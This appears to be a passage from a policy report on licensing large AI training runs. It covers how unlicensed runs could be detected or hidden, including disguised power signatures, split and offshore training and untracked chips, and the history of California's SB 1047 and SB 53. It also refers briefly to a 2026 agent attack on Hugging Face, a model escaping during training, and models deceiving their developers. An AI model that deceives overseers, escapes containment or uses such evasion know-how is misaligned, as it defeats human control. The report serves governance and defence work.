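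The largest runs will probably become more conspicuous. Epoch AI expects their power demand to grow by 2.2 to 2.9 times a year and reach 4,000 to 16,000 MW by 2030. But a run of any given size will become less conspicuous as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that 10,000 MW can support about 3.7 million newer Nvidia chips with a combined peak speed of 2 × 10²² FLOP per second. At the paper's assumed 30% utilization, each chip does more than four times the useful work of an H100, and each megawatt does about 1.7 times as much. A 10 MW data center could therefore complete 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over six months with the newer chips, compared with 11 months with H100s. This probably overstates the newer chips' advantage, because their peak speed seems to assume less precise arithmetic.

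A developer could also train more slowly. About 9,100 H100s could finish 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and a data center that size would fall just under the satellite limit. The delay would be a disadvantage in a fast-moving industry, but a developer that could not get a license might accept it.

Lowering the licensing threshold would cover more of the dangerous runs but make unlicensed ones harder to detect. If officials lowered it to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to keep up with better training methods, a run just large enough to need a license would fit in a data center of about 1 MW, which looks like an ordinary building in satellite images.

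Big data centers pose a different problem because they can finish a run quickly. About 300,000 H100s, roughly the capacity of the largest data centers at the end of 2025, would finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 11 days. Epoch AI's 10,000 MW cluster would take under five hours. Officials who knew exactly where such a cluster was might still discover the run too late, so they would need continuous information about what its chips were doing.

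### Chips that nobody can account for

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored data centers from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to remain feasible even if the threshold falls far. Inspectors can watch each monitored chip and, as a last resort, cut power to the whole site. New chips are relatively easy to track because Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need.

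As the compute threshold for a license falls, finding hidden chips is the first enforcement task to become impossible. Using data from Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips can be traced to an owner. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, less than 4% of them, used together, could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one with close to 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

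If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the rules began. The search would be easier if they started before more chips became hard to trace. However, Koopmanschap and Barten considered only technical feasibility, and a government might refuse to let foreign inspectors count its chips.

### Which methods are ready

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways of using computing hardware to enforce AI rules. Methods rated "near-term" need engineering work but no fundamental research, those rated as requiring research and development (R&D) have no working prototype, and those rated "speculative" are only concepts.

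| Method | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by developers | usable now | depend on honesty |
| Cloud providers' records | usable now | miss companies' own data centers |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | near-term | customers can use several providers |
| Inspection of data centers | usable now | takes many inspectors and is not continuous |
| Power monitoring | usable now to find large loads, near-term to identify AI training | other industries also use power steadily |
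| Classifying workloads | usable now with cooperative providers, near-term against evasion | disguised workloads |
| Chip registry and software location checks | near-term | chips already sold |
| Chips that count operations or enforce licenses | requires R&D | years of development |
| Runs that several governments must approve cryptographically | speculative | no prototype |

The methods that are ready now work mostly on developers who cooperate. EU officials rely on developers' own compute figures, as American officials did under Biden's order, and neither government created an independent technical way to check them. Honest reports are still useful because they give officials a list of known runs to compare with other records.

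Cloud providers can supply some of those records. Their billing already requires them to know how many chip-hours each customer buys, what kind of chips the customer uses and how the chips are networked. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to issue warnings when a customer's total reaches set fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. A customer could avoid these warnings by spreading the work among several providers. BLOOM, a language model that took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, could have appeared in the records as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. An authority that collected every provider's reports could add them up if the identity checks revealed who was behind each account.

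Leading developers also own chips that would not appear in any cloud provider's records. Inspectors could check these through compute accounting, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), in which an operator shows that its declared work adds up to everything its chips could have done. The records would have to be very complete. In a month, 100,000 H100s can perform about 9 × 10²⁵ useful FLOP, so records that left a fifth of that unexplained could hide a run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the threshold in ControlAI's proposal.

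Inspectors could then test a sample of the declared work. In one proposed method, a developer regularly saves the model's parameters during training, and inspectors repeat a short stretch of the training to see whether they get the same result. Ansari thinks the technique still needs R&D. The test would also reveal a good deal about the developer's methods unless it ran on a computer both sides trusted.

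Chips could also report their location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. This method could reveal that a chip had been moved abroad, but not what it was computing.

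### Recognizing training from electricity use

A training run makes a data center's power use rise and fall in a steady rhythm. About once a second, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Chips used to answer users' questions don't produce such a steady rhythm.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter on a data center's power supply, which officials could install and protect without trusting the operator. The rhythm of a training run's power use drifts as chips slow down or overheat, so the paper uses a method from sonar that follows a wandering signal. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of the simulated runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

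They also tried eight ways of hiding a run. The most effective defeated the method in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of the runs over a whole day. In small training experiments, disguised runs also needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same loss. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take between 6.4 million and 12 million chip-days, and officials would have two to four times as long to notice it.

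False alarms would be manageable only with the longer observations. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute observation, a single data center would set off about three false alarms a day. The day-long test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would mean about one false alarm a day across 1,000 data centers. Ansari complained in April that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, so these figures are a useful start. But they come from simulations, and the meter detects any workload with a regular cycle, not only AI training. Officials also have to know about a data center already to attach the meter to it.

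Cloud providers can look more closely by monitoring chip activity and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests where nobody tried to fool them. Kimpson and colleagues cite another that was 98% accurate in ordinary conditions but between 43% and 87% accurate when operators disguised the hardest workloads.

RL may be harder to recognize than pre-training because so much of it is inference. In INTELLECT-2, an RL run spread over more than 800 nodes (separate groups of computers), generating the model's attempts at tasks took four times as much compute as updating its parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A classifier that only distinguishes training from inference could mistake most of that work for ordinary use. This is a serious weakness in a licensing system meant to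 prevent takeover, since models learn to act during RL.

### Chips that refuse to run without a license

These methods all detect a run after it has started, but a chip could prevent one. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. This "guarantee processor" would count the operations behind each intermediate result and attach a signed receipt, and the next chip would add its own operations to the total. The developer could then prove that a model had used less than a certain amount of compute without revealing the exact amount or the model's design.

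The same processor could enforce a training license. Once a run reached the threshold, the chips would stop unless they had a cryptographic license, which only the authority could sign. The license would have to expire regularly, because a chip's owner could block a stop signal but could not forge a renewal. Each license could require signatures from several governments, and small groups of chips could be allowed to work without one. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the chip's secret key and perhaps disable the chip permanently.

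The system would need several things that do not exist yet. The enclosure would have to withstand attacks by governments with advanced laboratories. The design would have to be open so that rival countries could check it, and those countries would also have to trust the factories that made the hardware. The counting would have to work across thousands of chips without missing or double-counting anything, and Petrie and his colleagues have not fully solved the problem of compute hidden in what looks like ordinary training data. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to be less secure.

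Some of the parts are already available. Ansari notes that the H100 has counters for its operations, but they were built for debugging, and an owner could interfere with them through the chip's software. Another design scatters thousands of small license-checking circuits across the chip. Ten thousand circuits of about 40,000 transistors each would use only about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

The time needed to deploy licensing hardware is a bigger obstacle than the space it takes up on the chip. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the hardware and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use, and concludes that the total is likely to be six to eight years or more. If work began in 2026, the chips would probably not be in wide enough use before 2032. By then, in Ansari's pessimistic scenario, other countries' chip factories and better ways of spreading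 out training would have weakened governments' control over the supply of chips. Licensing hardware in new chips would also do nothing about older chips, including the million or so that nobody can account for.

These chips would give whoever signed the licenses great power over other countries' computing. Requiring several signatures would reduce the risk of abuse, but one government could then block a run for commercial or political reasons. Countries that import their chips may therefore prefer inspections, which reveal violations without letting a foreign government disable their chips.

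### Spreading out the work

A developer trying to avoid detection could split a run into smaller jobs, spread it across several sites or move it to a country with weaker rules. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways of spreading out a run. A large company can connect its own data centers, or many separate participants can train a model together over the internet.

A large company could spread a training run across many sites at little extra cost. Epoch AI worked out how to split a 10,000 MW run among 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 km of dedicated optical cable. The run would take at most 5% longer, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. Companies might do this simply because no single place could supply enough electricity. Satellites would find all the sites, since each would use hundreds of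 megawatts, but officials would still have to work out that the 23 data centers were training one model.

Smaller sites are harder to find, but the connections between them are slower. Developers get around this by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before combining the results, a technique called DiLoCo. The copies drift apart while they train separately, which makes training less efficient. According to Epoch AI, using eight nodes instead of one is equivalent to losing a third of the compute, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute for the same result. With 10,000 nodes, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in one place would require about 20 million chip-days.

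The penalty for splitting up a training run may shrink. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version of DiLoCo in which groups of chips no longer wait for each other. It reports results comparable to those of standard training, though the real experiments used thousands of chips and the failures of larger systems were only simulated. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, breakdowns limited a conventional system to useful work 40% of the time, compared with 86% for a system divided into 16 groups. Google researchers designed the method for reliability, but it could also make a run harder to stop, since the other groups keep training when one goes offline.

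Decentralized runs over the internet are still small. At the end of 2025 the largest had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute behind the biggest models. The largest active network Epoch AI found ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At that speed it would need about four months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and three and a half years to reach 10²⁶. The compute used in decentralized runs has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs, but Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up before 2030.

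Most decentralized training runs recruit participants publicly, so officials could easily learn about them. Stopping one would be harder, because no single company or data center controls it. A secret run would need every participant to keep quiet, and each additional site would give investigators another chance to find a whistleblower, a purchase record or an unexplained power bill.

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by training abroad. A domestic authority cannot inspect a foreign data center or demand its cloud records, although it can try to keep advanced chips from reaching it. A licensed developer could also rent chips abroad through a company it did not openly control. Identity checks would catch this only if the foreign provider ran them and shared the results.

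### Why one missed run matters

Many laws work reasonably well even if some people break them. An environmental agency that catches nine in ten illegal polluters prevents most of the damage. In a sudden takeover, a single system could cause all of the damage, so the authority would have to find the run that produced it. Suppose that 20 developers a year tried to train without a license and that officials had a 95% chance of catching each of them. The chance of catching all 20 would be about 36%, and on average one would get through every year.

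Most unlicensed runs that escape detection would probably be harmless, and heavy penalties would discourage some developers from trying. The developers most likely to build the first dangerous system also have the largest data centers, which are the easiest to find. Detection therefore has a good chance of working as long as a dangerous system needs close to the largest amount of compute available. Once better methods allow someone to train one in a building that looks like a supermarket, officials could catch almost every illegal run and still miss a dangerous one.

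## California's SB 1047 and its veto

In 2024 California's lawmakers tried to regulate very large training runs before they began. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February, and the Senate passed an early version 32 to 1. In late August the Assembly passed the final version 48 to 16 and the Senate agreed to it 30 to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

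SB 1047 would not have created a training license. In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection complained of misconceptions about the bill and wrote in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that it set up no "state-sponsored licensing regime". Wiener's first version came closer to one, though, and anyone drafting a licensing law would face the objections that led lawmakers to weaken that version.

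### The models it covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Developers would estimate this cost themselves when training started. In June, the committee's staff estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the compute threshold, so the bill would apply only to future models.

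A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have taken on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. Anyone who spent less would have had no duties as a developer. The original developer would still have had to take reasonable care that modified versions of its model did not pose an unreasonable risk of severe harm.

The cost condition would have let the threshold drift upward. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million to rent, so a run would have needed about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to cost $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations every year, but it could have adjusted the dollar figures only for inflation. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, $100 million would buy about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP three years later. If training methods also became three times as efficient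 each year, a run of that size would match one of about 10²⁸ FLOP with the original methods, about 70 times the initial 1.4 × 10²⁶. The committee's staff saw part of this problem, noting that lawmakers might have to change the cost figure themselves if models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP became cheap and proved dangerous.

### Duties before training and duties before use

Before starting the initial training of a covered model, a developer would have had to:

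- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by attackers with great expertise and resources;
- be able to shut down promptly the training run, the model and every modified version under its control;
- write and put into effect a safety and security protocol that described its safeguards, its testing procedure, how it would assess the risks of later modifications and when it would order a shutdown;
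- make senior staff responsible for ensuring that everyone working on the model followed the protocol;
- publish the protocol, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public, and send a copy to the state's Attorney General, who could ask for the full text;
- take reasonable care over any other measures needed to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

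The bill's definition of critical harm covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain other causes, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and acts that a model carried out with little human oversight and that would be serious crimes if a person committed them. A takeover would almost certainly have fit the last description.

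Other duties would have applied once the model existed. Before releasing it, or using it for anything except training it, evaluating it or complying with the law, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, add safeguards, and make sure that people could trace the model's actions back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released or used the model.

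These rules would have covered much of internal deployment. A company would have had to assess a new model before using it to write software or help develop a successor. But the rules made an exception for training and evaluation, so the ban on risky use would not have applied to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began in a hacking test, or to the escape on September 20, 2026, which happened during training. In both cases, the public's protection would have depended on the security and shutdown measures the company had prepared before the run.

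The bill did not require anyone to approve those measures, and the Attorney General did not have to read the protocol or reply. A company could have published its protocol and started the run on the same day.

The state could have acted afterward. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance once a year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an order against a company that broke the rules. Fines for violating the safety duties would have applied only if the violation caused injury, death, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A first fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute, or $10 million if the compute cost $100 million. A fine could not undo a takeover, and a company that neglected its shutdown system would not have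 been fined if no such harm or threat resulted.

The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough compute to train a covered model, ask about its business, assess whether it planned to train one, and be able to cut it off. But these duties would have applied only to clusters with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 100,000 Nvidia H100s. A cluster of 37,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and its operator would have had none of these duties.

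### How earlier versions came closer to a license

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), as Wiener introduced it on February 7, would have required developers to decide before training each model whether they could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer had to be able to reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, allowing a margin for safety and for improvements that people might make after training. The developer would then certify the determination, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

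A developer could qualify by showing that its model would do worse on all the relevant tests than an existing model that either was clearly harmless or already had a determination. This could work for a company behind the leaders, but not for one training the most capable model yet, because no existing model would outperform it.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train, but it had to adopt security measures, a shutdown capability and a protocol much like those in the final bill. It also had to "refrain from initiating training" if there was still an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. The rule covered takeover because it included harm caused by the model itself. The developer would have judged the risk on its own, so this was a legal duty rather than a licensing requirement.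 Still, no other part of any version of SB 1047 could have made a proposed run unlawful because of what the model might do.

The Frontier Model Division could not have approved or rejected runs, but developers would have had to follow its guidance before they started training, and their protocols would have had to meet any further criteria it set. The division could have used these powers to tighten the conditions for training year by year without ruling on a particular run.

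Lawmakers removed these features over the next six months. The California Legislature's April text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) made the safety determination an optional "limited duty exemption", and a developer that claimed it in good faith but wrongly could correct the error after training. The April text kept the duty to refrain from risky training.

In June the Assembly committee removed the exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce had argued that developers were in a "perpetual catch-22", because they needed to train a model to find out whether it qualified and could not train it until they knew. This was an exaggeration, because a developer could skip the exemption and accept the full duties. But the Chamber was right that nobody can reliably certify that a model is harmless before it exists. The committee's staff added that it made little sense to treat models above a certain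 size as inherently risky and then excuse some of them. Their solution was to require every covered developer to take precautions, whatever it predicted about its model.

If a licensing law made applicants prove that a future model would lack dangerous abilities, either no honest applicant for a leading model would qualify or officials would accept guesses. That is another reason for a licensing authority to ask mainly about security, monitoring and shutdown systems.

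The June amendments also replaced the duty to refrain from risky training with a general duty to take reasonable measures against unreasonable risks. The committee's staff had objected to the word "refrain" in a similar clause about release, because it arguably required a developer only to try not to release a dangerous model, but they rewrote that clause as a clear prohibition. For a short time, the bill also included a requirement that, from 2028, developers get a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a covered model.

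The last major changes came on August 15. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division because critics worried about "excessive institutional overhead", and moved its main tasks to an existing agency. Developers now had to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. They no longer had to specify their tests before training, because testing is often a process of trial and error. The amendments also replaced the certificate with the yearly audit and removed the penalty of perjury. A TechRepublic headline, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, attributed the changes to Anthropic.

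| Version (2024) | Before training | State oversight |
|---|---|---|
| February | Developer must decide whether it can rule out hazardous capabilities; if it cannot, it must take precautions and must not train if an unreasonable risk remains | New division receives certifications and issues guidance that developers must follow |
| April | Ruling out hazardous capabilities becomes optional; the ban on unreasonably risky training stays | Much the same |
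| June | Every covered developer takes precautions; the ban on unreasonably risky training goes | Five-member board supervises the division, which accredits auditors |
| August (final) | Developer takes reasonable care and need not specify its tests in advance | Existing agency updates thresholds and issues guidance that developers must consider; a nine-member board approves both |

Removing the division mattered more for preventing a takeover than changing the legal standard did. A board and an agency could have updated the thresholds and published advice, but no state office would have been responsible for following each developer's work. A licensing system needs experienced officials, and they would have had to come from somewhere else.

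### The arguments over the bill

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would write into law what large AI companies had already committed to do, according to ASIS's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Supporters argued that the law would burden companies little if they were keeping their promises, and that the public needed it if they were not. The committee's staff quoted current and former employees of AI companies who had written that their employers had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. Those incentives are strongest, and voluntary safeguards are easiest to drop, when a competitor is about to overtake a company.

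The staff also quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which warned that governments will almost certainly regulate too late if they wait for concrete harm. This warning is close to the argument from sudden takeover, and it supports the bill's timing, because a company cannot usefully install a shutdown system after a model has escaped. The warning is weaker support for the bill's contents, since a developer with good precautions could still have trained a model that defeated them.

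The main organized opposition came from business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. Jennifer Barrera, the Chamber of Commerce's president, said after the veto that the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024). This is hard to accept as a general claim, because the bill covered only runs costing over $100 million, and writing a protocol would have been a small part of that cost.

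The opponents had a stronger case on open models. The Chamber argued that developers could be liable for uses they could not control, and that responsibility should rest with the person who intended harm. The June amendments partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, so developers would not have had to build a remote kill switch into downloadable models.

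The committee's staff pointed out that the bill would hold a developer responsible for versions of its model that others had fine-tuned with up to almost a third of the original training compute. They doubted that anyone could guarantee the safety of all those versions. Fine-tuning can take far less data than the original training. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 trained on about 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI said that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, were enough to start changing a model's behavior. That is one token for every 65 million in the original training. Giving a model a new dangerous ability is harder than changing its behavior, but fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards from a model that already has a dangerous ability.

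By August the bill required developers to take reasonable care rather than guarantee safety, and it would have held them liable only if their model had caused or materially enabled the harm. Even so, a company that published its model's parameters could not have known how a court would judge its precautions against modifications it had never seen. Some companies would probably have kept their largest models closed. People worried about takeover may welcome this, since nobody can recall a published model, but people who want power over AI spread among many organizations have good reason to regret it.

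### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to how the bill chose its targets. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he did not dispute that AI might cause one or that California might have to regulate without the federal government.

Newsom's first objection was that lawmakers had relied on a model's cost and size instead of evaluating its "actual risks". Size is an imperfect guide to danger, but the bill used it only to decide which developers had to take precautions and test their models. Whether a company could then release a model depended on the risk it posed. Heim and Koessler and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* both recommend using compute this way, and before training there is no model to evaluate. The objection would have been stronger against a law that banned every run above a certain size.

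Newsom also warned that smaller, specialized models could prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. This is a serious point about biological weapons, and SB 1047 lacked the lower threshold for biological models that President Biden's executive order had set. The warning applies less to takeover. A small model that designs proteins might help a criminal, but it would lack the broad skills needed to deceive its developers, break out of a data center and hold on to power. However, better methods will put those skills within reach of general models trained for much less than $100 million, which the bill exempted. The danger from smaller models is a reason to lower the threshold or add a special one for biology, but Newsom used it as a reason to have no law for the largest models.

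Newsom thought the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models. Any law that covers part of a problem might do this, and lawmakers can reduce the danger by explaining what the law leaves out. A stronger, related worry is that people might have assumed someone in the state government had approved a large run as safe, when the developer had only written and submitted a protocol. That misunderstanding would be dangerous if a takeover could begin during training, because companies and the public might feel less need for the missing independent checks.

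His last complaint about coverage was that the bill ignored whether a company used a system for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. Regulators of medical software or hiring tools should look at how people use a system, but use has little bearing on sudden takeover. A general-purpose model that answers simple questions has the same parameters and abilities when someone connects it to software tools and gives it a harder task. Nobody would have classed the internal test behind the July attack as a sensitive use. A law organized around risky uses would miss a dangerous model until someone put it to such a use, and the model could try to escape before then.

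Behind all of these was Newsom's demand for evidence. He wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of how AI systems and their abilities were developing. Such analysis would improve almost any AI law, though few studies of that kind existed when he vetoed the bill. But someone who expects a sudden jump in abilities, or a model that hides its abilities, would think he had asked for evidence that might arrive too late.

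Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) quoted Teri Olle, the director of one of the sponsoring groups, as saying that the veto forfeited the country's "most promising opportunity" to put guardrails on AI development. Since then, no American law has required developers to meet any conditions before they start a large training run.

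### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. The report questioned whether compute alone was a good trigger for regulation and recommended an approach that people came to call "trust but verify". Companies would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies would check their claims.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It kept SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but counts later fine-tuning toward it. Like SB 1047, it requires developers to publish a safety document and report serious incidents, but it gives them longer than 72 hours to report. It leaves out the duties SB 1047 would have imposed before training, so a developer may start a covered run without first securing the model, proving it can shut the run down or writing a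 protocol for it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the choice behind SB 53 as a dilemma. Governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act before they understand the risks, but they may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report calls SB 53 a first step and says California will still have to respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

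Relying on disclosure does little to prevent a takeover that starts during a single training run, because legislators need time to pass a law in response.

OpenAI's staff had to end the run of September 20, 2026, by hand. If SB 1047 had become law and the model had been large enough to be covered, the Attorney General could have argued that OpenAI had broken its duty to be able to shut down promptly, and asked a court to make the company repair the system before training resumed. SB 53 sets no standard for shutting down a run, and OpenAI decided for itself when the repair was good enough.

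## Capabilities gained after training

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use training compute to determine which models they cover. But a model can become much more capable after training, even if nobody changes its parameters. Its developer or users can build better software around it, let it use more compute on each task, or have many copies work together. These changes aren't training runs, so they wouldn't need a training license.

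Improvements made after training may make a licensed model more capable than officials forecast when they approved it. They may also make an exempt model as capable as one that would have needed a license, without any official having considered it.

### Scaffolding, longer work and many copies

A language model alone only takes in and produces text, so it needs added software, called scaffolding, to look things up, run a program or keep track of earlier work. AutoGPT, a popular program from 2023, had GPT-4 break a goal into smaller tasks, rank them, save the list and work through it. That year, researchers also connected GPT-4 to the web, equipment manuals and a laboratory robot. When asked for ibuprofen, the system looked up the chemistry, planned a procedure and wrote the code to control the robot, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*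 (2023), by Davidson, Denain and colleagues.

A model can also use more inference compute on a task. It can spend longer on one attempt, checking and correcting its work as it goes, or make many attempts and submit the best. A long attempt lets it finish bigger jobs, while many attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

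chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds at a task 2% of the time would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. This helps only if a person or program can recognize the attempt that worked.

Many copies can make those attempts at once. They can also divide a job, share what they learn and check each other's work, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did. Researchers know much less about how much this cooperation helps. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* says many multi-agent systems in 2025 relied on "fancy prompts" and predicts that developers will train agents to cooperate instead. Part of the gain would then come from training, which a threshold that included RL would count.

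### Measuring the gain in training compute

Davidson and his colleagues used the compute-equivalent gain to compare improvements as different as a web browser and a better prompt. This gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. To calculate it, a researcher takes a model trained with C FLOP, measures its score with the enhancement, and estimates C′, the training compute that a similar model would need to reach that score without the enhancement. The gain is C′ ÷ C.

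Suppose developers need a license to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and one developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵. If new scaffolding has a compute-equivalent gain of 5, the model will perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is above the threshold, but the developer does not need a license to write the scaffolding.

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain of more than 5, and some had more than 20. Several required a little fine-tuning, usually with less than 1% of the original training compute. The ones in this table required no additional training:

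| Enhancement | Kind of test | Compute-equivalent gain | Increase in inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the model a few solved examples | language understanding | more than 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking it to reason step by step | math word problems | about 9 | up to 10 times |
| LATS, a program that explores and tests several solutions | programming | more than 10 | about 80 times |
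| Having AlphaCode, a programming model, make 1,000 times as many attempts | programming | more than 100 | about 1,000 times |

These figures are rough. Davidson and his colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the researchers whose results they used may have chosen tests that favored the new technique. Davidson's team found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when it used data from more recent models. An enhancement also tends to help with only a few kinds of task, while more training compute helps with almost all of them, so a fivefold gain on one test does not make a model as useful as one trained with five times the compute.

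The measure cannot be applied to some agents. A model without scaffolding cannot operate a laboratory robot, however much compute went into its training, so C′ does not exist. This is a problem for an authority worried about takeover, because breaking into computers and working unsupervised for days also depend heavily on tools and memory.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure to the first reasoning models in August 2025. On three science and mathematics tests, they had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 over earlier models. But developers had used RL to teach the reasoning models to reason, so only part of that gain came after training.

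### How much training compute inference can replace

Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay from Oxford University, gives a rule of thumb for exchanging one kind of compute for the other:

effective training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference compute)^0.7

Under this rule, a hundredfold increase in inference is worth about 25 times as much training compute, and a ten-thousandfold increase about 630 times. With the larger increase, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶, which Ord rounds up to 10²⁷. The rule fits the AlphaCode result well, predicting that 1,000 times as many attempts are worth about 126 times the training compute.

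Extra inference can replace training compute only up to a point. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference usually replaces about 100 times the training compute, after which performance levels off. They estimate that in mathematics and programming it levels off later, with increases of 100,000 to a million times replacing 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute. Ord thinks developers are quickly learning to use more inference before performance stops rising. OpenAI's o3 model used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

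The best recent evidence comes from *More compute, more capability*, in which researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute gave the same models small and large token budgets and compared the results. With 2.5 million tokens, the most advanced models had an estimated 80% chance of completing a hacking task that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on a task that would take about 14 hours. On software engineering tests, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

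Extra inference helped most where a model could check its own work, for example by running the code it had written. On HealthBench, a medical test that offers little such feedback, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A takeover would probably involve both kinds of work, since a system could more easily test whether it had broken into a server than whether its developers still trusted it.

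Ord argues in a later essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, that inference accounts for most of the recent progress. If he is right, a license at the start of pre-training controls a shrinking part of what makes models capable. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives a reason for caution, because heavier RL and greater use of inference arrived within the same few months, which makes their effects hard to separate. Officials can count RL as training, so a license could cover much more of the recent gains if they came from RL than if they came from inference.

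### One model, two scores

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published the model's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by experiment, and people can solve all of the games. Astra's best score was 62.7% with one kind of scaffolding and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

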